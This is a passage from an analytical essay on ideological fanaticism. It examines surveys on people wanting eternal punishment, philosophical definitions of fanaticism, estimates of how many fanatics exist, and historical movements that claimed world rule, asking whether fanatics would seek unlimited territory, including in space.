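Agreement with such a statement could mean very little, so Althaus and his co-authors checked it against answers to two other questions. One asked how long the most evil people should have to endure unbearable pain, with options ranging from "Not at all" through minutes, hours and millions of years to "Forever". The other asked what percentage of the world's people deserve unbearable pain forever. The researchers counted respondents as "consistent and concerning" only if they agreed with the statement, chose "Forever", and gave a percentage of at least 1%, or about 80 million people.

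By this measure, 11–14% of respondents in the US, the UK and Pakistan wanted to create hell, as did 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. The figures for the other two statements were somewhat lower, at 7–11% in the first group and 16–24% in the second. Belief in hell cannot fully explain these answers, because most people in China are atheists or agnostics. The gap between countries is hard to interpret because the American and British respondents in these comparisons came from the recruitment site Prolific, while the others came from Positly. The two sites attract different people even within the US, where 39% of the Prolific sample were atheist or agnostic, compared with about 14% of a Positly sample.

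These percentages come from only 1,084 of the 3,082 people. The rest failed attention checks, did not say they had answered honestly, gave no valid age, or seriously contradicted themselves, for instance by answering that 80% of people deserve extremely happy lives and 60% deserve unbearable pain forever. In Pakistan, only 13% of the sample remained after these exclusions, and their answers were still inconsistent. Of this group, 51% agreed that people should create hell, 25% also chose "Forever", and 10.5% passed all three tests. A stricter selection of 748 people across the six countries gave similar but somewhat less punitive results.

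Althaus and his co-authors acknowledge these weaknesses. They suggest that many people who were hurrying to earn money may have read the question as "Evil people: Yay or boo?" and answered "very boo". Requiring three matching answers removes most people who click at random, but it does much less to remove someone who picks the harshest option every time to show how much he hates evil. It is unclear what he would do if he had the power to act on his answers. Some respondents may also have been thinking of hell as a deterrent, and they would have no reason to keep it running once there was nobody left to deter.

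Wanting to create hell had a correlation of 0.25 with a sadism questionnaire, which the team picked because none of its items mention people deserving to suffer. This correlation is weak, and sadism would account for only about 6% of the differences between respondents. Correlations with items about fanaticism were slightly stronger, from 0.26 to 0.37, and the strongest was with the view that society should enforce the respondent's core principles whether or not others agree. This fits the idea that someone may want endless punishment because he thinks it is right, not because he would enjoy it. Respondents who tend to agree with any statement would also push all of these correlations up.

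The usual objection to such surveys is that answering takes no effort, while acting does. The fanaticism essay replies that powerful AI could remove this difference, because acting on a wish might then only require telling a machine about it. That is a fair point about effort, but it does not show that people would give the same answer if they knew it would count. The survey also did not ask respondents to give up anything. Someone who would like an eternal prison in principle might prefer to use the energy it needs for his grandchildren instead.

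### An experiment that could tell

Participants in the money games had to pay real money to cause a tiny harm, while the survey asked about unlimited harm without attaching a price to it. To find out whether anyone's wish to harm grows with his means, researchers would have to give the same people budgets of very different sizes and see how much of each they spend on harm. The table shows what three imaginary people might do. The first loses interest in harm after spending €50 on it. The second always spends 1% of his budget on it. The third values each extra euro of harm equally, but starts spending on harm only after he has spent €1,000 on himself.

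| Budget | Loses interest after €50 | Always spends 1% | Linear wish above €1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100 | €50 | €1 | €0 |
| €1,000 | €50 | €10 | €0 |
| €10,000 | €50 | €100 | €9,000 |

The person who seems most inclined to harm others when given €100 spends the least on harm when given €10,000, so any study that tests no amount above €100 would rank people in the wrong order.

Researchers could afford to offer players large budgets by telling them truthfully that only one decision in several hundred, chosen at random, will be carried out, or by working in places where €100 is a month's pay. The victims should be strangers who have received the same windfall as the player and cannot retaliate, which would remove most of the envy and fear that complicate the existing games. Players should be able to give money away as well as keep it or destroy other people's, because someone with both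 kind and cruel aims might never act on the cruel one if the kind one is stronger. The number of victims should vary independently of the amount of money, so that a player could choose between taking €1 from each of 1,000 people and taking €1,000 from one.

The experiment in *Measuring the Distribution of Spitefulness* gave people repeated, free and unobservable chances to harm strangers, and measured how much of the possible harm they chose to do. *Aggression's Longitudinal Links With Forecasted (and Felt) Aggressive Pleasure* (2026) surveyed 469 undergraduates three times to test whether pleasure in aggression leads to more aggression later. Combining the two approaches, with much larger budgets, would show whether people who harm others the first time want to do more, the same or less harm the tenth time.

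Punishment is harder to test because no ethics committee would allow unbearable pain. A survey could still ask people how they would divide a fixed supply of energy between keeping a murderer in pain for another thousand years and keeping their own descendants comfortable, then ask again with ten times the supply. It could specify that nobody else would ever learn of the punishment, which would rule out deterrence as a reason. It could also offer a world in which the murder never happened. Anyone who still preferred the world with the murder and the punishment would be much more worrying than the people who agreed that hell should exist.

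## How fanaticism differs from strong moral conviction

Some survey respondents who said that hell should exist may have been thinking of justice rather than pleasure in others' suffering. Abolitionists and suffragettes also felt strongly about justice. A definition of fanaticism that covers everyone with an uncompromising cause would include many people who made the world less cruel, as well as altruists who want distant galaxies for good purposes.

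### Certainty, hatred and violence

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* defines fanaticism by three components. The first is dogmatic certainty. A fanatic believes that some book, leader or party has the whole truth, and that doubting it is wicked as well as mistaken. Rudolf Hess, Hitler's deputy, declared that Hitler was always right, and the Khmer Rouge taught Cambodians that its organisation could not make mistakes.

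The second component is a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an irredeemably evil "them". Even allies who disagree about a detail can come to be counted as evil, as Trotsky's followers were under Stalin. The third component is a readiness to use any means. To someone who believes that only evil people stand between humanity and a perfect society, mercy and law start to look like obstacles. In 1918 a Bolshevik newspaper promised that the Bolsheviks would make their own hearts cruel.

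Althaus and his co-authors argue that the most dangerous fanatics have high degrees of certainty, hatred and willingness to use violence. They imagine a "Bayesian Nazi", who holds Nazi beliefs but revises them in proportion to the evidence, and so could still change his mind. They add that someone who hates nobody has no reason to harm people on a large scale, and that someone who hates but refuses to use violence does little damage.

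This is roughly right, but each part needs a qualification. A Nazi with an army who was only 95% sure of his ideology, and open to better evidence, could still do terrible harm before he changed his mind. Certainty matters more for how long the harm lasts, which is important when someone might hold territory for millions of years. Readiness to use violence also has to include readiness to let others use it, since a man who would never hit anyone can still sign an order or instruct a machine.

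Hatred may not be necessary for fanaticism either. *Fanaticism and sacred values*, by the philosopher Katsafanas, describes Charles Freeman, a nineteenth-century Massachusetts farmer who believed that God was testing him as he had tested Abraham. Freeman stabbed his sleeping daughter to death, expecting God to stop him, and then expected her to rise on the third day. When she did not, he explained that a "day" in scripture could be of any length. Katsafanas considers this as clear a case of fanaticism as any. Freeman was certain and willing to do almost anything, but he did not think his daughter was evil, so the three-part account fits him badly. It works better as a description of the fanaticism behind mass atrocities than as a definition of the word, and a ruler like Freeman could sacrifice a great many people without hating any of them.

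Martin Luther King Jr. is the essay's example of strong conviction without fanaticism. He is an easy case because he lacked all three components of fanaticism. His views were radical for his time, but he stayed open to evidence, looked for allies across racial lines and opposed violence.

### What philosophers have meant by a fanatic

In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), the British philosopher R. M. Hare argued that anyone who makes a moral judgement must be willing to apply it to himself. Someone who says that Jews ought to die must accept that he ought to die if he turns out to be Jewish. Most Nazis would presumably drop the principle if they discovered they were Jewish, but Hare's fanatic would agree that he too should be sent to the gas chamber. He puts his ideal above everyone's interests, including his own, so nobody can accuse him of inconsistency or selfishness.

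In *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare added that the fanatic could be right only if his desire were stronger than all his victims' desires put together, and doubted that any real person wanted anything that much. This reassurance assumes that fanatics can't copy themselves. A fanatic who could make a billion digital copies of himself might claim that their combined desires outweighed those of his victims.

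Katsafanas begins with an older view, which he finds in Locke, Hume and Kant among others. On this view, a fanatic is totally committed to an ideal, refuses to examine it critically, and believes that it has some authority beyond reason, such as a revelation. Katsafanas objects that this description also seems to fit Pope Francis and a devout Buddhist sage, who leave other people in peace. He calls such people "true believers" and says that a fanatic meets four conditions:

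- He holds a sacred value, which he will not trade for ordinary goods in any quantity and will not expose to doubt.
- He needs to treat it as sacred to hold his own identity together.
- He thinks that its status is in danger if other people do not accept it.
- He identifies with a group that shares it.

The third condition, feeling that one's values are threatened when others don't share them, is the least obvious. Katsafanas's example is a man who opposes same-sex marriage, not because he expects it to make traditional marriages rarer, but because he feels it makes them less sacred. The Amish, by contrast, live by demanding values and seem untroubled that their neighbours don't.

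This condition may explain why some fanatics would want to control other people's settlements. An Amish community could live on its own planet and leave others alone, but a fanatic would still be troubled by unbelievers elsewhere even if he had his own planet.

Quassim Cassam, in *Extremism* (2022), makes the content of the ideal part of the definition. His fanatics have unwarranted contempt for other people's ideals and interests, and trample on them in pursuit of "perverted" ideals of their own. It follows that nobody with a good cause can be a fanatic. (Extremism itself is an awkward concept here. Berger (2024), in *The Social Construction of Extremism*, notes that most definitions treat it as a fringe phenomenon, which leaves out movements that take power.)

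John Brown, the American abolitionist, is a hard case for Cassam. In 1856 Brown and his sons dragged five supporters of slavery from their homes and hacked them to death. Three years later he raided a federal armoury, hoping to start an uprising. In *What's so bad about fanaticism?*, Katsafanas (2024) sees signs that Brown was a fanatic, although his cause was just. Katsafanas asks why we should call only one of two people a fanatic if they have the same psychology and opposite causes. He separates fanaticism from devotion. A devoted person may also be closed to argument and make enormous sacrifices, but he can live with disagreement, whereas a fanatic sees disagreement itself as an attack.

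Katsafanas's approach is more useful for deciding who should control territory. Everybody thinks their own ideals are sound, so a rule against perverted ideals would exclude whoever the people who wrote it disliked. People with different ideals could more easily agree on how a claimant must treat those who disagree with him. But what happens inside a galaxy still depends on what its owner believes.

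### Conviction without fanaticism can still reduce tolerance

Psychologists have found that moral conviction has drawbacks even in people who are nowhere near fanatical. *Moral conviction* (Skitka, Bauman and Sargis, 2005), which the fanaticism essay cites, found that people with stronger moral convictions about an issue wanted more distance from those who disagreed, which in one study meant physical distance. Groups whose members disagreed on such an issue also showed less goodwill and had more trouble agreeing on a procedure for settling it. These effects remained after the researchers accounted for how extreme, important and certain people's attitudes were, so seeing a question as a moral one seems to have an effect beyond that of caring about it.

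So King's convictions did not naturally make him patient with his opponents, and his patience may have taken effort. The same is probably true of altruists with cosmic ambitions. Still, moving one's chair is far less extreme than supporting a massacre. The finding shows that conviction can push people toward the second component, an "us" against a "them", but most people with strong convictions never go very far in that direction.

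### The other meaning of "fanaticism"

Decision theorists use "fanaticism" in a different sense. The Effective Altruism Forum wiki's entry *Fanaticism* describes it as an apparent problem for moral theories that prefer a minuscule chance of enormous value to a modest value for certain. Suppose a charity can either save 1,000 lives for sure or take a one-in-a-billion chance of saving 10 trillion. Multiplying lives by probability, the gamble saves 10,000 on average, so a theory that only maximises the average recommends it, even though it will almost certainly save nobody. Many people think this shows that something is wrong with such theories, but the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson argues the opposite in *In defense of fanaticism* (2022).

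A fanatic in this sense can be tolerant, peaceful and full of doubt. She might give her savings to a research project that she expects to fail. An ideological fanatic usually expects to win. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* warns against confusing the two, though one person can be both, as one of the objections below explains.

### Two claims to a galaxy

The amount of resources people want does not show which of them are dangerous. A religious fanatic and a scope-sensitive altruist, whose concern for others grows with the number of beings affected, might each ask for an empty galaxy. The altruist wants to fill it with happy lives, while the fanatic wants to fill it with the faithful and use a few thousand planets to punish unbelievers. Both consider this a duty, and both would gladly take a second galaxy.

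Althaus and his co-authors say that sensitivity to scale is not itself a problem and is arguably part of genuine moral concern. In their view, fanatics lack humility, moderation, concern for people who disagree with them, and limits on what they will do for their goals. This list gives four questions for the two claimants.

| Question | The altruist | The fanatic |
|---|---|---|
| Can anything change the plan? | She invites outsiders to check whether the inhabitants are really happy, and says what would make her stop. | He regards an inspection as an insult to God. |
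| What will they not do to get it? | She won't break a treaty or attack a rival settler. | He thinks that promises to unbelievers don't count. |
| Will they settle for less? | She accepts half the galaxy, or shares all of it with people who care more about wisdom than happiness. | He sees half as a betrayal, since sinners would rule the rest. |
| What happens to their opponents? | They can live there comfortably or leave. | They suffer, because he thinks they deserve to. |

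The last question matters most for preventing extreme suffering. Someone who fails only the first is close to Katsafanas's true believer, and could be a good neighbour. But "concern for opponents" has to mean concern for their welfare as they themselves understand it. Otherwise, an inquisitor could pass by saying that he tortures a heretic out of love, because he sincerely believes that a week of torture will save the heretic from endless torment.

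A real altruist might also behave worse than the one in the table. If she thinks every unsettled planet means billions of happy lives lost, she might decide that keeping a treaty sacrifices far too much, break it and start a war. She would then be dangerous, but for a different reason from the fanatic. She would not want anyone to suffer, and once she controlled the galaxy she would want as little suffering there as possible. Hare's distinction helps explain the difference, because her ideal consists of other people's interests, while the fanatic's overrides them.

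Good behaviour also proves little while a person or group is weak. After his failed coup in 1923, Hitler said that his party would have to hold its nose and enter parliament. Better evidence comes from occasions when a group could have got away with cruelty, such as its treatment of members who want to leave. A group that beats its own dissenters when nobody is watching is unlikely to treat distant strangers better.

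Asking whether someone would settle for less separates fanaticism from strong moral conviction most sharply if the fanatic is honest. Althaus has written that fanaticism can lock in drastic disagreements about values, potentially leaving no room for trade or compromise. An honest fanatic is therefore fairly easy to identify, because he will refuse offers that a merely greedy person would take, but a patient fanatic could accept half and wait for a chance to get the rest.

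### Can altruists and liberals become fanatics?

One reader of the essay objected that longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a moral priority of our time, could itself produce fanatics. Suppose the future could contain 10^30 lives. Raising the chance of that future by one in a billion billion would then be worth a trillion lives on average, more than a hundred times the number of people alive today. Someone who trusted this calculation completely could use it to excuse almost any crime. He would be a fanatic in the decision theorist's sense, and his certainty would also make him much like the ideological fanatics this report describes.

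The authors agreed with the concern. They had already written in a footnote to their essay that effective altruism, the movement for doing as much good as possible with limited resources, might itself become fanatical. This is one reason they would rather promote classical liberalism, whose rules, such as the separation of powers, are more concrete. Another footnote covers radical negative utilitarians, who care above all about reducing suffering. The authors estimate that there are fewer than 1,000 of them worldwide and say that prominent negative utilitarians emphasise cooperation.

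The small number of longtermists is only mildly reassuring, because they are among the few people who think about distant stars and would meet little competition for them. A better safeguard, and the one the paper favours, is a commitment to rules that hold even when expected value seems to favour breaking them. An altruist who accepts such rules only while they maximise expected value has not really accepted a limit on how they pursue their goals.

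Other critics argued that liberal states have also killed on principle, and that a confident, apparently reasonable worldview can do as much damage as open zealotry. In 1965 and 1966, the Indonesian army and its allies killed between 500,000 and a million people in an anti-communist purge, with US encouragement and support. One critic added that the British Empire had used classical liberal ideas to justify doing nothing about major famines.

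Althaus and his coauthors called the Indonesian killings one of the worst atrocities of the twentieth century and accepted that the United States bore substantial responsibility. But they blamed fanatical anti-communism, in which the struggle was between good and evil and any means were allowed, and said that liberal states had failed to live up to their own principles. Critics quickly pointed out that a communist could say the same about Stalin. The reply was that the cases differ in structure. American officials had to hide their actions from Congress and the public because they were violating the system's rules, and the government later released the documents. Leninists, on the other hand, advocate concentrating power in a single party. Althaus agreed that liberals should not be complacent about their own errors.

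The point about correction is good and matches the first question in the table, but attributing the killings to fanaticism is less convincing. If every ideological massacre by a liberal state counts as a lapse into fanaticism, no massacre could ever count against liberalism. The label is informative only if people can apply it before the killing starts. The officials who supported the purge probably did score highly on the three components at the time, which suggests that fanaticism about one enemy can exist inside a government that is tolerant in most other ways.

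### How many fanatics there are

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* estimates that between 500 million and 1 billion people, about 6–12% of humanity, are ideological fanatics. No global survey has measured all three components of fanaticism, so the paper mostly uses support for ideological violence as a proxy, on the grounds that people who endorse such violence must usually be confident in their beliefs and hate the victims. It estimates each group separately.

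| Group | Estimate | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Christian fundamentalists | 200–250 million | About 15% of African Christians thought that violence against civilians in defence of Christianity could be justified. About 20% of US adults agreed that God had called Christians to "exercise dominion" over American society. |
| Radical Muslims | about 400 million | About 350 million supported the death penalty for leaving Islam. |
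| Extreme ethno-nationalists | 50–400 million | There is very little direct evidence. |
| Radical communists and others on the far left | 5–50 million | The authors guess that 5–25% of the Chinese Communist Party's 100 million members are true believers. |

These figures add up to between 655 million and 1.1 billion, but the final estimate is lower to allow for people who belong to more than one group. Gallup data from 2008–2010, cited as a check, imply that about 760 million adults thought individuals or small groups were sometimes justified in killing civilians.

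According to the essay, much of the data is 10 to 20 years old, people may exaggerate or hide their support for violence in surveys, and the total depends heavily on where one draws the line. The essay's own figures illustrate the last point. The American question about dominion does not mention violence. About 150 million Muslims thought that suicide bombing in defence of Islam was sometimes or often justified, far fewer than supported executing people who leave the faith. Counting only those 150 million and the roughly 100 million African Christians who could justify attacks on civilians gives 250 million people, compared with the essay's 600 to 650 million for the two religions. Requiring clear evidence of all three components would presumably reduce the number further.

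The Gallup figure is a weak check, because people can think that killing civilians is sometimes justified without being certain of anything or dividing humanity into two camps. For example, anyone who approves of John Brown's killing of five pro-slavery settlers in 1856 would have to say that it is sometimes justified.

None of these surveys measured how much territory people wanted. A man who wants his own country to execute apostates may not care what strangers believe a thousand light years away. Some fraction of the 500 million to 1 billion people would both count as fanatics and want resources without limit, but no survey has measured how large that fraction is.

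## Ideologies that claimed the whole world

As evidence that fanatics are more ambitious than other people, *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* lists Hitler's thousand-year Reich, the communist hope of world revolution, and the global caliphate that Osama bin Laden and the Islamic State wanted. Slogans are weak evidence, because people can claim the whole world and make little effort to take it. How far fanatics went and why they stopped are better evidence of how much territory they want.

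### The Mongols

In 1245 Pope Innocent IV wrote to the Mongols to ask why they had invaded Christian countries. Güyük, a grandson of Genghis Khan, replied the next year that "all the lands have been made subject to me", and ordered the pope to come at once and serve him (Macmillan's *Contrasting Views*, a set of sources for history students, reprints the letter in English). As proof, he argued that nobody could have conquered so much against God's will. Anyone who reasons this way will grow more certain of his mandate with each victory.

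Mongol ambitions seem to have grown with success. When Genghis Khan became ruler of the steppe tribes in 1206, he apparently wanted to rule only other nomads. Maiorov and Pow (2024), in *To «Conquer Rome and beyond Rome»*, argue that he claimed the whole world by the early 1220s, after conquering Khwarazm, an empire in Central Asia and Iran. Other historians think the claim took shape ten or twenty years later, under his successors. On either date, this is about the closest historical example of a desire that grew with the means of satisfying it. But Genghis Khan may have wanted the whole world all along and seen no point in saying so, like the man in the earlier model who looks entirely selfish until his wealth passes 1,000 units.

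Even so, the Mongols could in principle have finished conquering the world. Based on their ultimatums, Maiorov and Pow suggest that the Mongols would have considered it conquered once every sizeable population acknowledged their supremacy and paid tribute. In 1268 Güyük's cousin Qubilai reminded the Koreans that submission involved hostages, troops, food, postal stations, a census and Mongol overseers. Only inhabited countries could meet these demands, so an empty one would have offered the Mongols at most pasture.

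Historians also disagree about how seriously the Mongols pursued the claim in Europe. Denis Sinor thought their western conquests were largely a by-product of personal ambition and blunders, and Peter Jackson thinks they invaded Hungary to punish its king. Maiorov and Pow believe an assembly in 1235 decided to conquer the entire West. Their evidence includes the report of a Chinese envoy who, in 1237, saw boys of thirteen and fourteen marching with an army that did not plan to send them into battle for another three years. The report is good evidence that the Mongols planned a long war, but much of the other evidence comes from frightened outsiders, some of whom interpreted the invasion through prophecies about the end of the world.

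The Mongols left Hungary abruptly in 1242. According to Pow's *Conquest and Withdrawal* (2020), no explanation has won wide agreement among experts. Proposed explanations include heavy losses, strong fortifications, bad weather and the death of Ögödei, who had ruled the empire since 1229. The war in China also needed men, and only two in every ten went west. Quarrels after Ögödei's death eventually broke up the empire. By 1289 the Mongol ruler of Persia was seeking allies as an ordinary king would, offering Jerusalem to the king of France in return for help against Egypt.

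### The Spanish Requerimiento

In about 1513 a Spanish jurist, Juan López de Palacios Rubios, wrote the Requerimiento ("requirement") for conquistadors to read aloud to the people they met in the Americas. It told listeners that God had put Saint Peter in charge of the whole human race, and that a later pope had given their land to the Spanish crown. They could keep their families and property if they submitted, but if they refused, the Spaniards would make war on them and enslave them, and the document said any deaths would be their own fault. Conquistadors often read it in Spanish to people who knew no Spanish, and sometimes to empty villages.

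Under this doctrine the pope had authority over the whole world, but Spain claimed only part of it. In 1494 Spain and Portugal agreed on a line through the Atlantic that divided the new lands between them. In 1529 Charles V sold Portugal his claim to the Moluccas, the spice islands of what is now Indonesia, for 350,000 ducats. Nobody offered the islanders any of the money. A ruler who will sell part of what he considers a divine inheritance doesn't have the unbounded demand for resources that concerns this report.

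The Spanish stopped mainly where conquest became too expensive. The Mapuche of southern Chile fought them for about a century, until a Spanish governor accepted a river as the frontier in 1641. In the 1580s settlers in Manila sent Philip II a plan to conquer China, but he never tried it. Theologians had already attacked the doctrine. Francisco de Vitoria argued in 1539 that the pope had no civil power over the whole world, and in 1573 the crown replaced the Requerimiento and told its officials to speak of "pacification" instead of conquest. Expansion continued, into New Mexico for example, so the doctrine can't have contributed much to it.

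### Lebensraum, world revolution and the caliphate

Lebensraum, or "living space", was the Nazi doctrine that Germans needed more land to survive as a people. In *Mein Kampf*, Hitler considered other ways to feed a growing population, including birth control, better farming and foreign trade. He rejected them in favour of taking land in the east, mostly from Russia. He also wanted Germans to have more children, who would eventually need still more land, so by this reasoning no amount of territory would ever be enough.

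Historians disagree about whether Hitler meant to rule the world or only Europe, but his officials planned to remove more than 30 million people from eastern Europe and expected tens of millions to starve. Concessions did not satisfy him, and only total defeat stopped him. At Munich in 1938 Britain and France let him take the German-speaking borderlands of Czechoslovakia, and six months later he occupied Prague. The supposed need for land was false, because after the war West Germany had about half of Germany's pre-war territory and became much richer by trading. Few Germans had wanted to move east, and most of the settlers in annexed Poland were ethnic Germans whom the Nazis had brought from elsewhere in eastern Europe.

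The Bolsheviks wanted revolution in every country, although they did not want Russians to own everything. The Communist International, which they founded in 1919 to organise revolutions abroad, promised to fight for an international Soviet republic by all available means, including armed force. In 1920 the Red Army marched on Warsaw, hoping to reach Germany. The Poles defeated it, and communist risings in Germany and Hungary also failed. In 1924 Stalin began to argue that the Soviet Union could build socialism in one country without waiting for revolutions elsewhere.

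This doctrinal retreat did not reduce Stalin's demand for territory. He annexed eastern Poland in 1939 and the Baltic states in 1940, and after 1945 he controlled most of eastern Europe. Much of this land had belonged to the tsars or lay on the invasion route to Moscow, so a Russian nationalist might have wanted it too. Stalin could also bargain. In 1944 he agreed to leave Greece mostly to Britain, and he then gave the Greek communists little help.

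The Islamic State declared a caliphate in 2014 and called on all Muslims to obey its leader. Its slogan was "remaining and expanding". It recognised no national borders, and filmed a bulldozer breaking through the one between Iraq and Syria. At its peak it held roughly a third of each country. Althaus and his co-authors estimate that it had tens of thousands of fighters and a budget of about $2 billion, compared with hundreds of billions in American military spending. It fought nearly all its neighbours at once and lost its last village in Syria in 2019. Its leaders never gave up their claim to the caliphate, and groups loyal to them kept fighting elsewhere, especially in Africa.

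### Belief or pretext

Greed, fear and the wish for glory could explain much of this expansion without any creed. One way to test whether belief mattered is to look for costs that a cynical conqueror would have avoided. Many Ukrainians welcomed the German army in 1941 because they hated Stalin. Hitler could have used them as allies, but he treated them as inferiors whose land he wanted, and many turned against him. The Islamic State filmed its fighters beheading American hostages while the United States was deciding how far to enter the war. Althaus and his co-authors add that it wasted resources on Dabiq, a town of little military value, because a prophecy placed the final battle there. (When Dabiq fell in 2016, there was no great last stand, so even these believers could adjust a prophecy.)

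By this test, belief drove expansion most clearly in the German and Islamic State cases. It seems to have mattered much less to Stalin's choice of territory, and the Spaniards stood to gain gold and forced labour regardless of what the pope had said. The Mongol case is less clear. Raiding was already profitable before the Mongols claimed the world, but the claim may have made it harder for them to recognise an enemy as an equal and leave him alone.

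Eswaran (2021), in *Isolating the Roles of Religion Ethnicity and Political Ideology in Mass Atrocities*, combines the two explanations. In his model, people commit atrocities to acquire territory, and a sense of "us" against "them" strengthens the motive. Using data from 1800 to 2020, he finds that religion, ethnicity and political ideology are all associated with mass atrocities, religion more strongly than ethnicity. This fits the idea that creeds make ordinary conquest worse. It doesn't show whether a creed could create a demand for territory by itself, because the model assumes that demand exists.

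### Conquerors without a creed

A commenter on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* cited the Mongols as conquerors who needed no ideology. The authors replied that Genghis Khan may have believed in a divine right to world power, and the commenter answered that the early empire tolerated many religions. Both points are right. Maiorov and Pow's evidence makes the Mongols a poor example of conquest without a doctrine, but the doctrine required obedience rather than conversion, so Christians and Muslims who paid their taxes could go on praying as before.

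The paper's other reply, that pure conquerors would be open to compromise, partly fits the Mongols. They spared many cities that surrendered and let local rulers keep their thrones in return for tribute. But they understood peace as the other side's acceptance of dependence, so they would not negotiate over who was in charge. King Béla IV of Hungary, whose country they had devastated, complained to the pope around 1250 that they were angriest with him because he still refused to submit. Such a conqueror could do terrible harm to his neighbours, but would be satisfied if they obeyed him.

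The commenter compared ideology to a small rider on an elephant that would trample just as many people without him. He thought the rebels in nineteenth-century China had real grievances, and German anger over the First World War might have turned violent anyway. But he blamed ideology for the Great Purge, in which Stalin's police killed hundreds of thousands of Soviet citizens, because the purge was useless even to the Soviet state. The authors agreed that no single cause explains any atrocity, but thought the Holocaust, the Great Purge and the Cultural Revolution would probably not have happened without fanaticism.

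The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Conquest is much older than any of these ideologies and often happens without them, but it is hard to explain without an ideology why anyone would exterminate people who are no threat and have nothing worth stealing. If that is right, someone's ideology may be a better guide to what he will do to the people in a territory than to whether he will seize it.

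The commenter instead blamed imbalances of power, citing European colonisers as well as the Mongols. The authors replied that American dominance between about 1990 and 2015 coincided with unusually few wars between states, so what matters is the dominant power's values. But the Rwandan genocide also happened in that period, and the United States did not stop it. A dominant country with decent values can keep the peace between states and still choose not to intervene in a distant massacre.

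### Creeds that stopped at a border

Many people have believed their creed was true for everybody without trying to rule everybody. Christians spent their first three centuries without an army. Merchants and teachers carried Islam to much of Indonesia, and Jehovah's Witnesses preach in nearly every country but refuse military service. Some of this restraint came only from weakness. Once Christians had emperors and kings on their side, some used force, as when Charlemagne made baptism compulsory for the conquered Saxons.

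Ashoka is better evidence, because he was powerful when he stopped conquering. He ruled most of India in the third century BC and conquered Kalinga, on the east coast, in a war that killed perhaps 100,000 people. He then had inscriptions carved in which he regretted the slaughter and recommended conquest by moral teaching, though he kept Kalinga. He also sent Buddhist missionaries abroad.

Other universal claims faded over time. Ottoman sultans had called themselves rulers of the world, but in 1699, after losing a long war, the Ottomans gave up most of Hungary and let commissioners mark out a border, although the sultans kept their grand titles.

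Fanaticism does not reliably lead to unlimited territorial claims either. Althaus and his co-authors count only Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan as authoritarian states clearly governed by fanatical ideologies today. The Taliban's ambitions mostly end at Afghanistan's borders, and North Korea's rulers have fought for one peninsula. The authors also suggest that China's and Russia's present claims may be possible to satisfy, because both countries focus on land they say was historically theirs. The five cases above are a biased sample of fanatics because they were chosen for claiming the whole world.

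### Counting the dead since 1800

The broadest evidence about fanatical violence comes from *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*. Althaus and his co-authors listed 116 events since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people, and 266 million in total. The ten worst killed 181 million. The authors judged that fanaticism was at least one of the few most important causes of eight of those ten. The exceptions were the First World War and the Congo under King Leopold II of Belgium, where the main motive was greed.

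They then sorted the events with more than 500,000 deaths by motive and type of government. Of the 253 million deaths in these events, they attributed 174 million (69%) to fanatical actors and 40 million (16%) to actors who were not fanatical. The remaining 15% fell into neither group. Totalitarian regimes accounted for 60% of the deaths and democracies for less than 3%.

The tally leaves out unintended deaths because intended ones reveal more about what the killers wanted. This choice favours ideology as an explanation, since greed and indifference often kill through neglect, and the tally misses many of those victims. Some readers thought the choice was circular, because anyone who selects deliberate killings will naturally find killers with an ideology. It isn't quite circular, because people also kill deliberately for land or money, as Leopold's agents did.

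The large famines excluded give a rough idea of how much this matters. The table adds 27 million deaths for the famines of British India and 30 million for Mao's Great Leap Forward.

| Deaths counted | Total | Share attributed to fanatics |
|---|---|---|
| Original tally | 253 million | 69% |
| With the Indian famines | 280 million | 62% |
| With both, counting the Great Leap Forward as fanatical | 310 million | 66% |
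| With both, counting neither as fanatical | 310 million | 56% |

The share stays above half in every row, so the tally's start date may be a bigger weakness than the famines. Starting in 1800 excludes many of the best examples of mass death without a fanatical creed: the Mongol conquests, most of the European conquest of the Americas, and most deaths in the Atlantic and Islamic slave trades, which killed over 15 million people each. The paper also acknowledges that adjusting for world population would probably add the Napoleonic Wars and reduce the count from eight in ten to seven.

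They applied the rule about intention unevenly. For the Congo and for China's Taiping Rebellion and Dungan Revolt, they included deaths from hunger and disease because the records don't separate them well. They estimate that direct violence caused only about half of the deaths in the two Chinese conflicts.

The 69% is the share of deaths in which the authors thought fanaticism was a major factor, and some of those wars might have happened without it. They made these judgments themselves, knowing what they expected to find, and they say they are not historians. Independent figures partly support their account. *Introducing the Targeted Mass Killing Data Set* (2020) cites an estimate that genocides and mass killings have killed more than 84 million civilians since 1900, compared with about 36 million combatants killed in wars. By that estimate, the deliberate killing of civilians has caused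 more deaths than battle, but the figures don't show the killers' motives.

The tally measures killing rather than desire for land, which is a bigger problem for the question of surplus resources. Stalin and Mao killed mostly people they already ruled, and the Taiping Rebellion was a civil war. North Korea's government has made millions of people miserable, yet it has gained no territory for decades. The data give good reason to worry about what fanatics would do within the territory they held, but are much weaker evidence that they would want a great deal of it.

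### From conquered land to empty space

Other people imposed nearly all the limits on these movements. Poles stopped the Red Army, the Mapuche held the Spanish at the Biobío River, and the Allies destroyed the Nazi state. Conquerors also had to garrison what they took, so each province could make the next one harder to hold. An uninhabited star system has no army or rebels. If machines could build each new settlement from local materials, expansion might not get harder as it continued, and a claimant might meet no resistance until reaching territory someone else had claimed.

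Many of the motives would also disappear in empty space, where there is no one to tax, convert or humiliate, and no enemy whose defeat would make a king famous. Both the Mongol claim and the Requerimiento demanded obedience from people, and a lifeless planet has none. World revolution requires workers, and a caliph needs believers. Like a creed that only forbids blasphemy, these doctrines would give their followers little reason to want an empty galaxy.

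Lebensraum is the exception, because under that doctrine more land would support more people, who would then need more land. A movement that believed this would have a use for every habitable world. Yet the Nazis showed little interest in Antarctica, the one large empty territory within their reach. In early 1939 a German expedition flew over part of it and dropped metal darts marked with swastikas to support a claim. The expedition's sponsors mainly wanted a base for whaling, since Germany imported much of its fat, and no settlers followed. But Antarctica was useless for farming, which might not be true of a planet that future technology could make comfortable.

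Distance could also limit fanatical empires, as armies did in the past. The Mongol empire broke up among relatives who could reach one another on horseback in a few months. A ruler whose orders take a century to arrive would find it far harder to keep distant followers loyal to one version of a creed. That might prevent a single fanatical empire from covering a galaxy, but it wouldn't protect people living in a fragment where the worst version had won.

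## Whether abundance, security and better minds would weaken these motives

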